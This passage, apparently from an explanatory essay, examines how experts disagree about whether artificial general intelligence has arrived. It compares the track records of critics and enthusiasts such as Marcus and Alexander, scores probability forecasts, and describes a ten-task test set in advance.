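Experts worry both about claiming general intelligence too early and about noticing it too late. Marcus says society is placing "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, so for him a false claim could waste enormous resources. According to AAAI's report, AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and the survivors learned not to speculate. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Anyone who takes that risk seriously will worry more about noticing general intelligence too late.

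This explanation has the least direct evidence, because few surveys include questions about what standard of proof people apply. It also can't fully explain the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%. They disagreed this widely even though they only had to give a probability, not decide whether to announce anything.

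### Track records

Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about what earlier GPT models' mistakes meant. Marcus had published lists of questions that the models got wrong, and Alexander pointed out that later models got most of them right. Marcus replied that the models still lacked "cognitive models of the world" and that it was still easy to make them fail. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day.

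Alexander refused the bet because he expected to lose it. His short-term predictions were compatible with Marcus's, and both held up. GPT-4 fixed many old errors, and critics quickly found new ones. The two disagreed about whether the improvements would stop before models reached human level. Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had put to GPT-3, and she got 73% right to the model's 63%. He doubted that she lacked some essential component that adults have. One child's score is weak evidence, and Alexander was close to 50–50 on whether greater scale could produce the ability to model the world.

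The table compares some claims that people on each side have made.

| Claim | Made by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Later models will fix most listed errors | Alexander | Largely right |
| GPT-4 will still make many reasoning errors | Marcus | Right |
| Chatbots can competently do almost any information task (2023) | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Too strong for those models |
| GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Marcus | Right about its reception, but it more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale |
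| By 2030, a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (66% chance) | Alexander | Undecided |
| AI will have a 3.4-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A model reached 3.1 hours in May |

Critics look worse than enthusiasts if we count only the specific failures that models have overcome, partly because the critics named tasks anyone could check. Nobody can refute Huang's statement that AGI has arrived in the same way, because he didn't say what AGI would have to do, and that vagueness shouldn't count in his favor.

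Critics also make their view hard to refute when they replace each solved problem with a new one and keep the same diagnosis. In October 2025, Marcus told an audience that models couldn't label the parts of an elephant or draw three hands when asked. These were fair examples of unreliability, but if later models learn to do both, that should count as some evidence against the diagnosis.

His claim that the benefits of scale had begun to fade is harder to judge. GPT-5 did disappoint many users. Astra, which followed a year later, was OpenAI's largest training run and a clear improvement. But developers had also changed their training methods, so Astra's success doesn't show that greater scale alone was enough.

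#### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts are easier to compare when they are given as probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the Riemann proof counts as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, the experts who said 81% score (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04, and those who said 30% score (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. It may not count, because Alpöge contributed to the proof. One event also isn't enough to tell who forecasts better, because things with a 30% chance should still happen about three times in ten.

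The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are less ambiguous. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so models had already made more than four-fifths of the improvement the median expert predicted, with over seven months left. The panel expected rapid progress but probably still underestimated it. Mathematicians and forecasters made a similar mistake about the Riemann hypothesis.

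Experts do seem to be adjusting their views. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the increases reflect changes of mind rather than a new sample. However, they were predicting AI's effect on society, and they could raise that prediction while still thinking AGI was far off.

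In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. So Alexander, one of Marcus's best-known opponents, thinks AGI probably hasn't arrived. He lists lasting memory among the obstacles that might delay it, which is close to what Vinyals said was missing.

### Ten tasks chosen in advance

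Marcus has also helped specify what would count as strong evidence against his view. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed ten substantially different tasks in a post about where AI would be at the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

A system needs broad ability to meet the threshold. It can fail two of the ten tasks, but it can't make up for a third failure by excelling at the other seven. It must also be fairly reliable. Suppose a system gets one attempt at each task, with the same independent chance of success on each. It would pass the whole test only about 17% of the time if that chance were 60%, and about 93% of the time if it were 90%.

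Because the tasks are fixed in advance, an enthusiast can't pick whichever eight achievements a new model happens to have, and Marcus can't add an eleventh task after a model has passed. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a body or lasting memory may still not accept these ten tasks as sufficient. People would also have to agree on who judges the results and whether a single system must do all the tasks. The AGI Society's point about Navier–Stokes shows why the single-system requirement matters.

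Marcus referred to the test when he responded to Huang in September 2026, and the AGI Society included it in its comparison. Neither Huang nor Brockman cited a result on it when they announced AGI. The deadline in Marcus and Brundage's post was still more than a year away, so the lack of a pass didn't yet mean Brundage's side had lost.
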